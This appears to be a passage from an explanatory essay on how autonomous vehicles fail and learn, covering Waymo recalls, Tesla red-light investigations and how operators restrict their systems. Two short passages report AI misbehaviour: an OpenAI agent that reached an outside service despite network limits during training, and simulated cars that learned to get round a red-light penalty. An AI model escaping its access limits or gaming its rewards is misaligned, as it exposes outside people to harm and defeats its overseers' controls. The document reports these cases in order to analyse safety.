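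However, Koopman is judging from outside the company, and Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end design. A separate layer checks the planned paths, but it can block a path into a closed lane only if some part of the system has recognised the closure. A recognition error could therefore make both the learned planner and the check fail.

Waymo's engineers could test whether the car failed to recognize the closure or had the wrong priorities by replaying an incident in simulation and giving the planner the closure's exact boundaries. If the car then stayed out, it had failed to recognize the closure, and training on more freeway closures would be a sensible remedy. If it still drove in, its priorities were wrong. Jeon and colleagues did something similar when they corrected a network's internal prediction about another vehicle. Waymo's filing reports no such test, so a gap in the training data remains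 an inference.

The traffic break is a better candidate for a gap in the data, because drivers seldom encounter one. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before he moved to California. The first one he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, because an officer swerving across the road with the lights on probably doesn't want anyone to pass. Waymo's Gemini-based model is meant to help in unusual situations like this, but the company has not explained whether the model recognised the traffic break, or whether the planner failed to use correct information from it. The incident shows that a car with such a model can still mishandle an unusual situation, but it doesn't show that web training fails to help.

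Speed makes all these errors more dangerous. A car on a dry road needs about 86 metres to stop from 70 miles an hour (113 km/h) and 21 metres from 50 km/h, by the stopping-distance formula used earlier for the downpour. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, also points to delays in getting help from remote staff. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers over 150 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer.

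### School buses, flood water and hand signals

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus that had not yet retracted its arm.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on to clear the road.

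The documented cause is therefore a conflict between two parts of the software. The new prediction method may well have needed new training, but the filing doesn't mention any missing data. The case also shows why an update needs testing on old situations as well as new ones. The priority feature had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo changed a different part of the system.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that remaining stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin school district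 documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

The later incidents may have a different cause from the original fault, so they don't prove that the update failed to correct it. For instance, a parked van could hide a school bus's stop arm from the car, which would need a different fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA intends to identify the causes of these later incidents. If the cars missed unusual lights or stop arms, that would be much better evidence of a gap in the training data than anything in the 2025 recall.

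The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that a car on a faster road might slow down for such water but not stop.

The system detected the water but chose the wrong action, so this failure is not a reason to collect more pictures of floods. More examples of drivers stopping and turning back might have taught it what to do, as might a written rule, but the filing doesn't state which was missing. Two months earlier, Waymo had demonstrated a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo has not said whether the driving system trained in scenes like that. If it did, it might have learned to handle floods on slow streets but not on fast roads,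 where stopping suddenly risks a crash from behind.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As with the freeways, Waymo narrowed the operating domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

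The recall for police hand signals followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection after one of the officers directing traffic there signalled it to stop. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, before it filed the recall, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

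The car had recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it apparently stopped treating the instruction as valid once the officer was out of sight. Web photographs, however many, would be a poor source for this lesson, because a single photograph doesn't show how long an order to stop remains in force. Recordings of intersections would be better, provided they include moments when something blocks the view. Officials have not reported that Waymo lacked such recordings. The system also needs to remember what the officer signalled, but giving it memory creates a risk that it will learn simply to repeat what the car did a moment ago, as Wang and colleagues' driving-game experiment showed.

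Of these three failures, only the school bus fault has a published explanation of what went wrong in the software. In the other two, the car had already detected what mattered, which is a reason to doubt the common assumption that driving systems mishandle unusual events mainly because they cannot recognise them.

### Tesla and red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations with the system on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla approached a red light, drove into the intersection and hit another vehicle. In other reports, cars entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

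NHTSA opened this case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, before deciding whether the cars have a defect. The agency also wanted to know whether drivers had any warning and enough time to intervene, which matters because Tesla relies on them to correct the system's mistakes.

Some owners complained that their car did not stay stopped for an entire red light, and others that it displayed the wrong signal. The first complaint resembles the effect of future leakage, the labelling fault that researchers at KAIST corrected. Tesla's training recordings may also include drivers who ran red lights. But the car would behave the same way if its camera system misidentified the signal, and the complaints about the display suggest that this happened in at least some cases. So far, outsiders have only inferred that either data fault was involved.

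Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA reported that Tesla had acted to address the problem there. If Tesla corrected only that intersection, the same error could still occur at any other intersection with similar lights.

### People who exploit the service

In August 2026, Fortune reported that a prankster in San Francisco had sent some 50 Waymos to the same street. The cars could have blocked the street even if they had all driven flawlessly. More driving data would not prevent this, because the weakness is in how the service assigns cars to trips.

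There is no sign that the prank changed what Waymo's cars learned, so it doesn't overturn the earlier comparison with Tay, which treated hostile people as rare among those who produce road data. But it shows that people will experiment on a robotaxi service for fun, and that they can affect many cars at once without tampering with any of them. If Waymo trained on that evening's logs without checking them, it would also be training on unusual traffic, because the street was full of its own cars.

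In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside service during a training run, despite limits on its network access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards.

### Who was at risk while the systems learned

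Uber was testing an unfinished system on a public road, where it could harm anyone crossing. Herzberg had not agreed to take part. The company's main protection for her was an employee who was supposed to watch the road for hours, usually with nothing to do. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention this encourages.

Waymo tests its software before release, but it learned how the software handled some freeway closures from cars that were carrying passengers and driving close to road workers. Waymo can use these incidents to improve later versions, so the workers were exposed to part of its learning process, although the training itself took place elsewhere. Drivers who meet an oncoming Tesla are also exposed to its system, but unlike the Tesla's owner, they have not agreed to supervise it.

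Unlike a car, the OpenAI agent could not run anyone over, but it put at risk the people who ran or used the outside services it could reach. Those people might have been anywhere in the world. A learner that can contact real services is not in a buffered environment, even if its developer intended it to be.

After these failures, each operator restricted its system. Uber stopped its road tests and later put a second person in each car. Waymo stopped using freeways and some roads at risk of flooding, although it had no choice about freeways in California. OpenAI stopped training. These measures can take effect within hours, whereas a developer may need months to find out what a system should have learned, obtain suitable examples, retrain it and test the result.

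How well a limit holds depends partly on whether the system has been able to learn to get round it. The simulated cars in Tartu, for example, learned to get round the penalty for running red lights. Waymo's freeway ban is safer from this if separate software enforces it through the map and the driving model gets no reward for reaching a freeway. Training could still encourage the model to get round even such a limit if the developer rewarded shorter journeys and let the model influence the route.
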